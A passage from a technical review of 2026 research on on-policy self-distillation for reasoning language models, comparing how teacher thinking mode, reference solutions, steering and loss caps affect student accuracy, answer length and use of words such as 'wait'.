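Unlike the student, the teacher in the main OPSD experiments had a reference solution in its prompt and ran in thinking mode. Either difference could explain why the student improved. To separate their effects, Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with six kinds of teacher. The teacher's thinking mode was on or off, and its prompt held the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem.

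Qwen3's chat template, the fixed wording around each message, controls the thinking mode. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. With thinking off, the template inserts an empty, closed block, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. An OPSD teacher only scores the student's text, so thinking mode changes which text it treats as likely without giving it extra time to work on the problem. For example, a hesitation or a second attempt is normal in the middle of long reasoning but unusual in a finished answer.

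The table shows the students' accuracy with thinking off, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Before training, the model scored 19.3.

| Teacher | Correct solution | No solution | Solution to another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.2 |
| Not thinking | 19.5 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

The student's gains depended on the teacher's thinking mode, not on its access to the correct solution. A thinking teacher with no solution added 25.3 points, while a non-thinking teacher with the correct solution added only 0.2. Swapping the correct solution for an irrelevant one made almost no difference for either teacher.

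The correct solution seems to have hurt the student, since removing it raised the score by 11.5 points. The irrelevant solution hurt about as much, although its results varied a lot between seeds. This suggests that any finished solution in the prompt was harmful. Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, started at 10.1 and reached only 12.3 with no solution, 19.5 with the correct one and 22.1 with an irrelevant one. Reference text helped this model even when it was about the wrong problem.

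Across four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7B to 14B, turning on the teacher's thinking mode added 7.6 to 28.9 points on average. Replacing the correct solution with an irrelevant one changed the average by at most 2.2 points. Olmo has no thinking switch, so Adhinarta and colleagues compared two teachers for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. A teacher with the student's weights added 3.6 points, while Olmo-3-7B-Think, a related model trained separately to reason at length, added 13.8.

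OPSD's published scores came from tests with thinking on, and those tests can't settle the question. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B scored 63.1 before training and between 64.5 and 65.3 after training with each of the six kinds of teacher.

### Did the student learn, or just start thinking aloud?

Students trained with a thinking teacher seem to start reasoning in their answers even when thinking is off. In that mode, Qwen3 students wrote answers 2.72 to 5.82 times as long as before training, close to the length the untrained models write with thinking on. Up to 69.9% of these answers contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, although the template had already closed the thinking block. In those answers, the student reasoned in the first person, gave a result, wrote the marker and then set out a clean solution. The untrained models and the GRPO students never produced the stray marker, and students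 of non-thinking teachers produced it in at most 6.7% of answers.

So the training largely restored a behavior that the switch had turned off. With thinking turned on, the untrained model scored 63.1, well above the best student's 44.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's long solutions also did better than any of the self-taught students, with a score of 50.0.

The students may still have learned something of value. A test could compare the trained student with the untrained model in thinking mode at equal token counts. It would stop every answer at a fixed number of tokens, count unfinished answers as failures, and repeat this for a range of limits. If both models had the same accuracy at every limit, training would have done no more than turn on thinking mode. If the student were more accurate at the same limit, it would be using its tokens more effectively. A student that did better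 only at low limits would have learned to be brief, which saves money but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. Accuracy and average length, reported separately, can't distinguish these cases.

### Varying the thinking mode in training and testing

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) turned thinking mode on or off separately for the teacher's scoring, the student's rollouts and the final test, which gives eight combinations. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B on 3,200 maths problems, with three seeds, and tested the students on five competitions from 2024 to 2026.

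OPSD brought no lasting improvement when thinking was on for the teacher, the student in training and the student at test, or off for all three. On the two larger models, the biggest lasting gains came when the teacher had thinking on and the student was trained and tested with it off. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage" because it exploits the difference between two modes of the same model.

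They also repeated this combination with a teacher that saw only the problem. After 100 steps, its students scored higher than students whose teacher saw the solution, by 15.2 points on the 4B model and 8.6 points on the 8B model. On the 1.7B model, the difference was 1.4 points and too uncertain to count. At step 20, however, the students whose teacher saw the solution had been ahead by 1.0 to 1.9 points, so stopping there would have suggested that showing the teacher the solution helps.

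The reference solution adds little even though the teacher can use it. Qiu and Agarwal gave the 8B teacher 35 hard problems and had it answer them with thinking on. It solved none from the problem alone and 58.6% with the solution in its prompt, though across the three models a third of such successes closely copied the supplied text. The solution also helped the teacher recover from a student's mistake. When the 8B model continued a student's answer from just after an error, it reached a valid answer 88.5% of the time with the solution and 63.0% without it.

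But the teacher was poor at recognizing the mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal asked it whether a partial answer was correct so far, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the solution available. In most settings, the size of the teacher's disagreement with an answer, measured from its token probabilities, also separated wrong answers from right ones hardly better than chance. A model can therefore use a solution to write a correct answer without its probabilities showing where someone else's answer went wrong.

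Showing the teacher the solution can still help when teacher and student both think. In that setting, a teacher that sees only the problem gives no training signal, but adding the solution raised accuracy on the training questions by 2.8 to 7.4 points after about 16 passes through them.

Qiu and Agarwal also tested how much of the thinking mode's ability reaches a student that answers without it. They trained each model for about 16 passes on questions it had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off. Afterwards, the students solved these questions in 3.2% to 7.2% of attempts with thinking off and 61.7% to 78.2% with it on, so most of the ability did not transfer. The question sets were tiny, however, and the training amounted to about 30 weight updates for the smallest model and 6 for the largest, so longer training might transfer more.

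### Evidence that does not fit

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found large gains even when the teacher's thinking was off. They trained Qwen3-8B on either 10,000 maths problems from NuminaMath or 10,000 mostly scientific problems from MegaScience. The student's thinking was always off. Each column below averages four benchmarks suited to the training data.

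| Teacher | Trained on NuminaMath | Trained on MegaScience |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Not thinking, correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Not thinking, solution to another problem | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking, correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking, no solution | 60.3 | 60.8 |

As in the earlier experiments, only the thinking teachers helped much on MegaScience. On NuminaMath, the non-thinking teacher did as well as the thinking one when it had the correct solution, and better when it had a wrong one.

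Students of the two kinds of teacher were trained and tested under different settings. On NuminaMath, students of the non-thinking teacher could write up to 4,096 tokens during training, compared with 1,024 for the others. The cap on how much each vocabulary item could add to their loss was also far lower, at 0.0000001 instead of 0.06. In testing, their sampling settings discouraged repeated words more strongly. Shrestha and Tessier ran each condition once, so the effect of chance is also unknown.

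The low cap may matter most. If it works as in OPSD, it applies to nearly every token that the teacher rates higher than the student does, and those tokens no longer pull the student towards the teacher. In the earlier example with "wait", "so" and "thus", the optimizer would then lower the score of "so", even though it is the one token that the teacher rates higher. The large gains from the non-thinking teacher may therefore have little to do with imitating it. Consistent with this, Shrestha and Tessier found that the change in the student's predictions resembled the effect of a solution to another problem more than the effect of the correct solution.

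They also warn that one result doesn't prove that restored thinking caused the higher scores. With a thinking teacher, the student's predictions moved more in the direction of the model's thinking behavior than in the direction suggested by the solution. But when Shrestha and Tessier recomputed both directions using the text of an unrelated problem, the student's change matched them about as well. Much of the match must therefore come from something general, such as a shift in style.

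The reference solution did help in some of their experiments. With a thinking teacher on NuminaMath, it improved the 4B student on all three competition benchmarks and the 1.7B student on two of them. Together, the studies show that a thinking teacher often helps even without a solution.

### Can training move reasoning into the weights?

A student that has merely learned to think aloud saves nothing when people use it. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, tried to get the benefit of long reasoning without the length. First, Qwen3 in thinking mode writes out its reasoning for each training problem, and the pipeline keeps only the problems it solved. The teacher then receives the opening part of that reasoning in its prompt. The student, with thinking off, sees only the problem, and training applies the reverse KL to its rollouts:

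$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, z_{\le k}, y_{<t})\big)\right], \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha m \rfloor$$

Here *z* is the teacher's written reasoning, *m* is its length in tokens, and α is the fraction of *z* that the teacher gets as input but the student doesn't. Suppose *m* is 2,000 and α is 0.7. The teacher predicts the last 600 tokens from the first 1,400, so the student, which doesn't get those 1,400, learns to start where the last 600 begin. Kalwar and colleagues report that the students' reasoning does seem to begin in the middle.

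On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, hiding all the reasoning worked well. The student based on Qwen3-4B reached about 92% accuracy with roughly 290 tokens, while the teacher reached 94% with about 2,300. The untrained model with thinking off is a better comparison. It scored 86% with about 260 tokens, so the trained student gained about six points at nearly the same length. Some of that gain may come from practice on GSM8K's own training problems. On the much harder AIME 2025, only the student with 30% of the reasoning hidden came close to the teacher, and it needed about three quarters of the teacher's tokens.

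Kalwar and colleagues also used graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The untrained model scored 29% with thinking off and 92% with thinking on, when it used about 6,000 tokens. With 70% of the reasoning hidden, the student scored 97.5% with about 3,300 tokens. With all of it hidden, the student wrote only about 70 tokens and scored 12%, below the untrained model's 29% with thinking off.

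This task also had a comparison at equal token limits. When every answer was cut off at 4,000 tokens, the student with 30% of the reasoning hidden solved about 80% of the problems, while the teacher solved fewer than half. The students with 30%, 50% or 70% hidden beat the teacher at every limit. This shows that a student can solve more problems within the same token limit than the thinking model it learned from. The OPSD ablation lacks this kind of evidence.

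The variant with α set to zero is a useful control because its teacher thinks but sees no extra text, much like the teacher without a solution in the OPSD ablation. On graph colouring, its student scored 92.3% with about 6,400 tokens, roughly matching the teacher. This student had only learned to write out its thinking. Token savings appeared only when the teacher's prompt contained part of the reasoning. That text also carried some outside information, because the pipeline had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

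Kalwar and colleagues conclude from the drop to 12% that the student still needs some written steps for graph colouring, but another of their results shows that short answers can be enough for some graphs. When they fine-tuned the model directly on the final solutions, with no reasoning, it coloured 88.7% of new graphs of the same kind correctly, in about 68 tokens. However, it had learned a shortcut that worked only for that kind of graph. It scored 11.4% on harder graphs and 0% on GSM8K, where it wrote until it ran out of tokens. The student trained on its own rollouts with all the reasoning hidden did not find the shortcut, but it largely kept its other abilities and still scored 87.0% on GSM8K.

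### Using the difference between two efforts

A thinking teacher can also serve as an example of what to avoid. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (Ruan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the model scores each of the student's tokens twice, once after an instruction to think lightly and once after an instruction to think heavily. The advantage of a token is the difference:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x_{\mathrm{low}}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x_{\mathrm{high}}, y_{<t})$$

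Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.1 after the low-effort instruction and 0.4 after the high-effort one. Its advantage is about −1.39, so the student becomes less likely to write it. If "therefore" has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, its advantage is about +0.69, so the student becomes more likely to write it. The method doesn't use correct answers or an explicit length penalty.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on models that handle images as well as text. The table shows average accuracy and answer length over nine benchmarks when the teacher was a copy of the student.

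| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 52.9%, 2,120 tokens | 56.7%, 760 tokens |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.8%, 1,260 tokens | 65.9%, 580 tokens |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.3%, 1,140 tokens | 67.3%, 520 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-122A10B | 79.2%, 3,420 tokens | 80.7%, 2,810 tokens |

On the 8B model, training worked better than simply asking for shorter reasoning. The untrained model scored 62.9% with about 550 tokens when given the low-effort instruction. The trained model scored 4.4 points higher without the instruction, reaching 67.3% with 520 tokens. Training seems to have removed text that contributed little, whereas the instruction also removed some text that the model needed.

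The difference between the two scores is essential. When Ruan and colleagues trained the 2B model with Qwen3-VL-8B as the teacher and used only the low-effort score, answers grew slightly, from 2,120 to 2,250 tokens, and accuracy barely changed. With the difference, the student reached 57.0% accuracy with 910 tokens. This is probably because the low-effort score alone mainly measures how predictable a token is. Much of a long, repetitive argument is easy to predict, so this score does little to shorten it. Subtracting the high-effort score cancels what is predictable at both efforts and leaves what is specific to brief reasoning.

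Unlike ordinary distillation, the method keeps pushing the student towards shorter answers however short they get, because the teacher stays fixed and the student's own probabilities don't appear in the advantage. With the 8B teacher, the 2B student lost 1.8 points on one benchmark and 0.5 on another where its answers had been short to begin with. Someone using the method would need to monitor accuracy and stop training before it falls too far.

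### More computation without more text

A teacher can do extra computation on each token without writing longer reasoning. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and in *LoOPSD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) the teacher runs one block of those layers twice, without changing the weights. The method chooses the block by testing different options on up to 1,000 questions with known answers, then checks the best one on 100 others. The student runs each layer once and learns from the teacher's scores on the student's own rollouts. After 200 updates, the search for a block starts again from the improved student, for up to ten rounds.

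Fan and colleagues allowed 400 tokens for thinking and 128 for the answer. Under these limits, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 42.30% to 79.61% on GSM8K. The original model had probably run out of tokens on many questions. An earlier method called CRISP, whose teacher has no loop and is only told to reason concisely, reached 76.65% in one round. The looped teacher reached 78.09% in its first round, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to finish in time.

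The loop seems to help more on harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, the same model started at 33.2%, and one round raised its score to 37.8% with CRISP and 44.4% with the looped teacher. On GSM8K, however, the concise teacher was better for Qwen3-4B, with 87.7% against 84.4%.

To check whether the gains depended on the 400-token limit, Fan and colleagues tested two models on GSM8K at six thinking budgets, training a separate student for each. The looped teacher helped across a broad range of budgets. Combining the loop with the instruction to be concise improved both models at all six.

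### Training a model on its own written reasoning

The simplest way to reuse a model's reasoning is to write it out and fine-tune the model on the text, with no token-by-token scoring. Do, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with low and high effort settings. They built 922 training questions from Wikipedia tables, each with a verified answer and up to 96,000 tokens of source documents. They had the model write out reasoning for these questions, then fine-tuned it on that text. They trained and tested separate versions at low and high effort, using five benchmarks for the tests.

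Training on its own reasoning raised the model's average accuracy at low effort from 37.95% to 42.35%. This was about the same as the 42.23% it reached with reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family. At high effort, training on its own reasoning lowered the score from 48.9% to 47.46%. This small drop may be noise, because the untrained model's average over three runs was also about a point below 48.9%. Training on the larger model's reasoning still helped at high effort, raising the score to 53.22%.

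The low-effort result has two possible explanations besides high-effort reasoning passing into a low-effort model. One is access to the answers. In the main pipeline, the model that writes the reasoning works backwards from the verified answer, as in STaR. Seeing the answer made a large difference when gpt-oss-120b was the teacher. Its reasoning brought the low-effort student to 43.12%, averaged over three runs, when the teacher had seen the answers, but only to 38.34% when it had not. If gpt-oss-20b also saw the answers while writing its own training data, part of its gain came from them.

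The other possible explanation is longer output. After training on the larger model's reasoning, gpt-oss-20b wrote longer outputs, and the increase was greatest at low effort. If training on its own reasoning had the same effect, the low-effort student may again have improved partly by reasoning for longer. A model that already runs at high effort has less to gain from this, and Do and colleagues suggest that its own reasoning patterns add nothing new.

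## Why can self-teaching harm a student that already reasons at length?

The students that gained most from a thinking teacher trained with their own thinking switched off. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) kept thinking on, so the student trained on the same kind of long reasoning it would use when tested. All five models they studied became less accurate.

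Training used 15,000 maths problems, with the worked solutions shown only to the teacher. Training rollouts stopped at 4,096 tokens, but at test the models could write up to 38,912 tokens per answer. The table shows avg@16 in percent across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | Before training | After, main run | After, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
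| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | 59.8 |

All 15 runs ended up scoring lower than the untrained model. Olmo's average loss of 1.4 points could be due to chance, but the losses of the four Qwen models are too large for that. Most of the harm was to reliability. Out of 90 questions, the number that the trained models solved at least once in 16 attempts fell by only one to four.

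The loss also depended on how many tokens the models could write. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or better. At 32,768 tokens and above, they did no better and often did worse. Training had shortened the average answer from about 19,400 tokens to 15,400. Shorter answers are more likely to finish under a tight limit, but the untrained model gains more from a generous one. A developer who tested only at 8,192 tokens would probably have concluded that the training worked.

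### Which part of the setup does the damage?

The 4,096-token limit in training might cause some of the harm by teaching a model to stop early. To check this, Kaur and colleagues kept the limit and trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. They needed a different model as the teacher because a copy of the student without the solution would give no training signal at the start. With only the problem in its prompt, the larger teacher raised the student's score from 37.2% to 39.2% and left the length of its answers roughly unchanged. With the solution added, the same teacher lowered the score to 35.0%. The two-point gain could be chance, but the 4.2-point difference between teaching with and without the solution is too large for that. So the short limit can't explain the harm by itself, and the solution in the teacher's prompt contributes to it.

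The student's thinking mode during training also matters. In a separate experiment with about 30,000 problems, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when it trained with thinking on, but was 59.0% when it trained with thinking off. Thinking was on in both tests.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that self-distillation can raise or lower a student's score depending on how the student writes its training rollouts. They varied the rollouts and kept the problems, the reference texts and the frozen thinking teacher the same. On 384 test problems, with thinking on, Qwen3-1.7B scored 80.21% before this training. After 50 steps, it scored 83.55% if trained on short, direct answers and 75.95% if trained on long thinking rollouts. SmolLM3-3B, from a different model family, rose from 82.16% to 84.83% with direct answers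 and fell to 77.99% with thinking.

This comparison changes more than the thinking mode. Thinking rollouts are also much longer than direct answers, and the loss covered only their first 1,024 tokens but all of each direct answer. When Zhang and colleagues extended the loss to 4,096 tokens, or spread it across the reasoning, accuracy did not reliably change at the same number of steps. The limited coverage is therefore probably not the main cause.

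Kaur and colleagues saw a similar split when they replicated Self-Distillation Zero, which first trains a model to revise its own answers using reward feedback, then uses that reviser as the teacher in on-policy self-distillation. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, revision training raised the average on the three exams from 44.0% to 55.3%, and self-distillation raised it further to 57.9%. On Qwen3-4B with thinking on, revision training raised the average slightly, from 61.1% to 62.2%, but self-distillation then lowered it to 58.9%, so the harm came from the self-distillation stage.

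If the solution causes harm, showing the teacher less of it might help. When Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher only the final answer, students at long limits stayed closer to the untrained models, and their answers shrank less than with the full solution. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, students still got worse. After 50 steps on thinking rollouts, they had lost 5.0 points with a teacher given only the answer and 5.1 with one given a complete reasoning trace. After 100 steps, the losses were 2.9 and 7.4 points. Giving the teacher less may limit the damage in longer training, but it doesn't prevent it.

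Text other than a solution can also have this effect. Kaur and colleagues gave a Qwen3-8B teacher an instruction to be concise instead of a solution. Its student improved at low token limits but did worse than the untrained model at high ones.

### How a solution suppresses second thoughts

Kaur and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with how a model reasons on its own. At most positions, which they call locks, one next token is clearly the most likely. At a few others, which they call forks, the model could plausibly carry on, check its last step or try another method. They count a position as a lock if the most likely token has a probability above 65%, and as a fork if it is below 25%.

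As in the earlier example with "wait" and "so", a model that can see the solution has less need to stop and check, so fewer positions are forks. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, seeing the full solution lowered the teacher's median fork rate from about 0.083 to 0.035 and raised its median lock rate from about 0.69 to 0.77. The instruct model's fork rate stayed near 0.06 with or without the solution, which may be why self-teaching harms it less.

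Training then makes the student less likely to write "wait" at forks. In one rollout, the student wrote "But wait" while working towards a wrong answer to a geometry problem. The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gave "wait" about 1/140 of the student's probability. In another rollout, which reached the correct answer, the teacher gave one "but" less than 1/300,000 of the student's probability. A teacher without the solution generally supported such tokens.

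A teacher with the correct answer in its prompt can still discourage a check in a failing rollout. Qiu and Agarwal found that a model seldom recognizes the mistake in a partial answer, even when given the solution.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often teacher and student disagree in this way. In 3.9 million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B, they found 9,807 positions where the student's most likely token was a word such as "wait" or "maybe" and the informed teacher's was not. Only about one position in 400 was of this kind, but two thirds of them were among the 10% where the student was least certain, so training discourages these words mostly where the reasoning is most likely to change direction.

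After training, the students in Kaur and colleagues' study used verification words such as "check" 1.35 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 1.63. Backtracking words fell only slightly, from 6.45 to 6.29, as did hedges, from 3.79 to 3.62. The students checked their work fewer times overall, mainly because they wrote less. The fork rates also describe the teacher's predictions, not the trained student's behavior. Kaur and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't establish the cause of the lost accuracy.

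### Do missing expressions of doubt explain the loss?

Four months earlier, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had linked similar losses to the suppression of words that express uncertainty. They tracked ten such words, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check". First, they had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, answer 100 difficult problems with different amounts of help.

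| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The model's own answer, written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The answers became shorter and more confident as the prompt revealed more about the solution. Uncertainty words became rarer even relative to answer length, falling from about 14 per 1,000 tokens with no help to under 5 with the full solution.

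Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, either all written without help or all written with the full solution in view. The unaided answers lowered its AIME 2024 score only from 54.8% to 51.0%, but the others lowered it to 20.2%. Training on correct answers can therefore be very harmful. However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing words of doubt, because the harmful answers were also about six times shorter and relied on a solution that the student never sees.

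A more direct test used GRPO, with no informed teacher at all. Kim and colleagues capped the advantage of every uncertainty word at −0.5:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t, -0.5)$$

In the earlier group of four rollouts, the penalty would give a "wait" in the successful one −0.5 instead of +1.73. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is the best evidence that suppressing words like "wait" can itself do harm, but the penalty is crude because it also discourages "check" and "likely" where they express no doubt.

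Missing uncertainty words don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because Peng and colleagues found that restoring the words didn't restore accuracy. With thinking on throughout, OPSD lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 from 38.1% to 33.9%, and its uncertainty words fell from 10.3 to 7.9 per 1,000 tokens. The researchers then repeated the training, leaving out the loss at the half of positions where the student was least certain. Uncertainty words recovered to 10.7, but the score stayed at 33.9%. In this second run, the student received no correction at the positions where it most needed help.

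Accuracy can also fall without any loss of hesitation words. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's average on the three exams dropped from 59.4% to 52.5% after training in thinking mode. The rate of hesitation words hardly changed, from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens. The clearest change was that the student often cited a solution it had never seen.

Zhang and colleagues' results further complicate this explanation. Their informed teachers lowered the probability of correction words in both direct answers and thinking rollouts, yet training on direct answers helped. Removing or reducing the loss on those words changed the students' use of them by only about 1%. However, they tried this only on students with thinking off, so it doesn't test the setting in which the harm occurs.

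These experiments suggest that the student loses more than words of doubt, which mark only some of the affected decisions. Kaur and colleagues point out that a choice of method can also depend on an ordinary mathematical symbol or a connecting word. Researchers who only count uses of "wait" would miss those choices, and protecting the word would not preserve them.

### Can a better training signal prevent the harm?

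The simplest remedy, asking the teacher to express more doubt, did not stop the student's loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues told the teacher to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. This raised its uncertainty words from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer when it could see the solution, but it had used 182.5 without the solution. The new prompt also partly reversed the shortening of the student's answers.

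Peng and colleagues instead mix the teacher's predictions with those of the untrained model:

$$\pi^*(v) = U\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v) + (1-U)\,\pi_T(v)$$

The weight *U* lies between 0 and 1. It increases where the student is uncertain and the teacher strongly marks down the student's token. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.5 under the untrained model and 0.1 under the informed teacher. With *U* at 0.75, the target becomes 0.4, so the teacher lowers the probability much less. Elsewhere, the teacher's corrections still apply in full. This method improved on plain OPSD by up to 4.1 points on average, roughly the number of points Qwen3-1.7B had lost on AIME 2025 with plain OPSD.

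Chen and colleagues change the teacher's internal activations. They use the model's own reasoning to compute two directions, one associated with citing a solution and the other with reconsidering. While the teacher scores a rollout, they subtract the citing direction from the teacher's activations and add the reconsidering direction. They don't adjust the student's activations. The table shows average percent accuracy over the three exams.

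| Model | Before training | OPSD | OPSD with steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 63.9 | 60.6 | 63.3 |

Steering removed nearly all of the harm, but the resulting accuracy was within 1.7 points of the untrained models'. With four answers to each of 90 questions, differences that small are weak evidence that training improved the models at all.

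Another proposal, Wang and Peng's *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026), separates words for reconsidering ("Aha" markers) from words for carrying on ("Flow" markers). For some training problems, another model rewrites the reference reasoning so that "wait" becomes a statement such as "I'm checking", while keeping the mathematics and the order of the steps the same. The teacher sees this version, and both teacher and student receive an instruction to reason confidently. For the other problems, training uses a concise solution and the usual instruction.

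On AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, their method scored 61.3% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 60.8% for plain OPSD. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 58.6%, compared with 57.5%. Each gain amounts to less than one of the 60 questions. The student also trained with thinking turned off, so the experiment doesn't test whether separate markers would protect a student that trains with long reasoning.

### Why the harm is easy to miss on narrow tasks

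SDPO can shorten answers without making them less accurate, and in chemistry it made them more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how little the questions vary. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and SDPO's coding experiment had only 131 problems. A model trained repeatedly on the same kind of problem can drop its checks with little loss of accuracy.

To test this idea, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on sets of 1 to 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, SDPO lowered the model's scores most when the training set was smallest, and the scores stayed below their starting level even with the full set of about 14,000 problems.

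SDPO had a higher learning rate than GRPO in Adhinarta and colleagues' retest, which raises a doubt that Kim and colleagues also address. In maths, they found that cutting SDPO's rate to a tenth, to match GRPO's, only delayed the decline. Updating the teacher to follow the student did more damage than keeping it frozen. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which pushed the student further in the same direction.

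Self-teaching can also improve a thinking model's accuracy. When Kaur and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, Olmo-3-7B-Think gained an average of 1.6 points across Countdown and the three maths exams. This was the only change among the two thinking and two instruct models that was too large to attribute to chance. The effect of self-teaching therefore depends on the kind of training problem and the form of its solutions, as well as on whether the student thinks.

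### Length drift under teachers of different effort

A teacher's reasoning effort can also disrupt how long a student reasons. Ma (2026) studied this in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, using separate, stronger teachers. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, could reason for up to 98,304 tokens before writing a program. One teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, used a median of 82,000 thinking tokens at its highest effort and 16,000 at medium effort, but its scores at the two settings did not differ significantly.

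Ma first fine-tuned students on this teacher's answers, then had the teacher score their rollouts. When both teacher and student used the highest effort, the student's thinking reached the token limit from the first update, and by the third update none of its programs compiled. Medium effort for both, with a hint in the teacher's prompt, slowed the drift but didn't stop it, and the median length rose from 23,800 to 49,700 tokens in four updates. Cutting the learning rate to a third kept the length between 21,000 and 29,000 tokens but did not clearly improve the score.

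Without the initial fine-tuning, the same teacher had the opposite effect. The student's median reasoning length fell from around 60,000 tokens to about 1,500 within six updates, and its score dropped from 7.1 to below 4 out of 100. Ma tried to predict whether a student's reasoning would get longer or shorter, based on how readily the teacher would end it once the student had a finished program. The prediction was right in only one of four runs.

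Teachers closer to the student were much more stable. A frozen copy of one student, with no extra information, caused no measurable change in length. A copy that had improved through reinforcement learning kept the median length between 37,000 and 63,000 tokens and raised the score to 13.6. This suggests that a teacher with the student's own weights should avoid the most extreme drift. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, such a teacher shortened answers by only about a fifth, even with the full solution in its prompt, but that was enough to make most of the models less accurate.

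## How do the teacher's style and extra information leak into the student?

Learning from a teacher with a solution in its prompt has other side effects besides shorter answers and weaker self-correction. The student can copy the teacher's wording and format, as the Qwen3 students did when they wrote stray end-of-thinking markers. It can come to depend on information that it won't have when it is used. It can also reveal which records were in the teacher's prompts, which matters if those records are private.

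### Style outweighs mathematics in the training signal

Zhao and colleagues encountered the problem of wording while developing OPSD. They used word lists to sort the tokens in the student's answers to ten problems. The style list includes "wait", "maybe", "so" and "check", and the maths list includes "factor", "equation" and "denominator". They then measured the forward KL at each token. The table shows the averages when the student's thinking was off.

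| Model | Thinking teacher: style | Thinking teacher: maths | Non-thinking teacher: style | Non-thinking teacher: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

On the 8B model with a thinking teacher, teacher and student diverged about 13 times as much on style tokens as on maths tokens. The ratio was still about 11 with thinking off for both, so the difference in thinking mode is not the main cause. A more likely reason is that a calculation usually has only one acceptable next token, which teacher and student both predict, while the next sentence can begin in many ways.

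This imbalance is the reason for the cap in OPSD's loss. With vocabulary entries *v* and positions *n*, the capped loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cap}} = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n}\sum_{v} \min\left(p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\; \tau\right)$$

A capped contribution is a constant, so a capped token no longer pulls the student towards the teacher. In the earlier example with "wait", "so" and "thus", a cap τ of 0.1 affects only "so". The gradient on the logit for "so" changes from −0.3 to +0.12, for "wait" from +0.3 to 0, and for "thus" from 0 to −0.12.

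On Qwen3-1.7B, the cap prevented a collapse in AIME 2024 accuracy during training. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the cap's value, so a different one might work better. Word lists are also a crude way to separate style from substance. "Check" and "approach" count as style, although either can mark a real decision about how to solve the problem.

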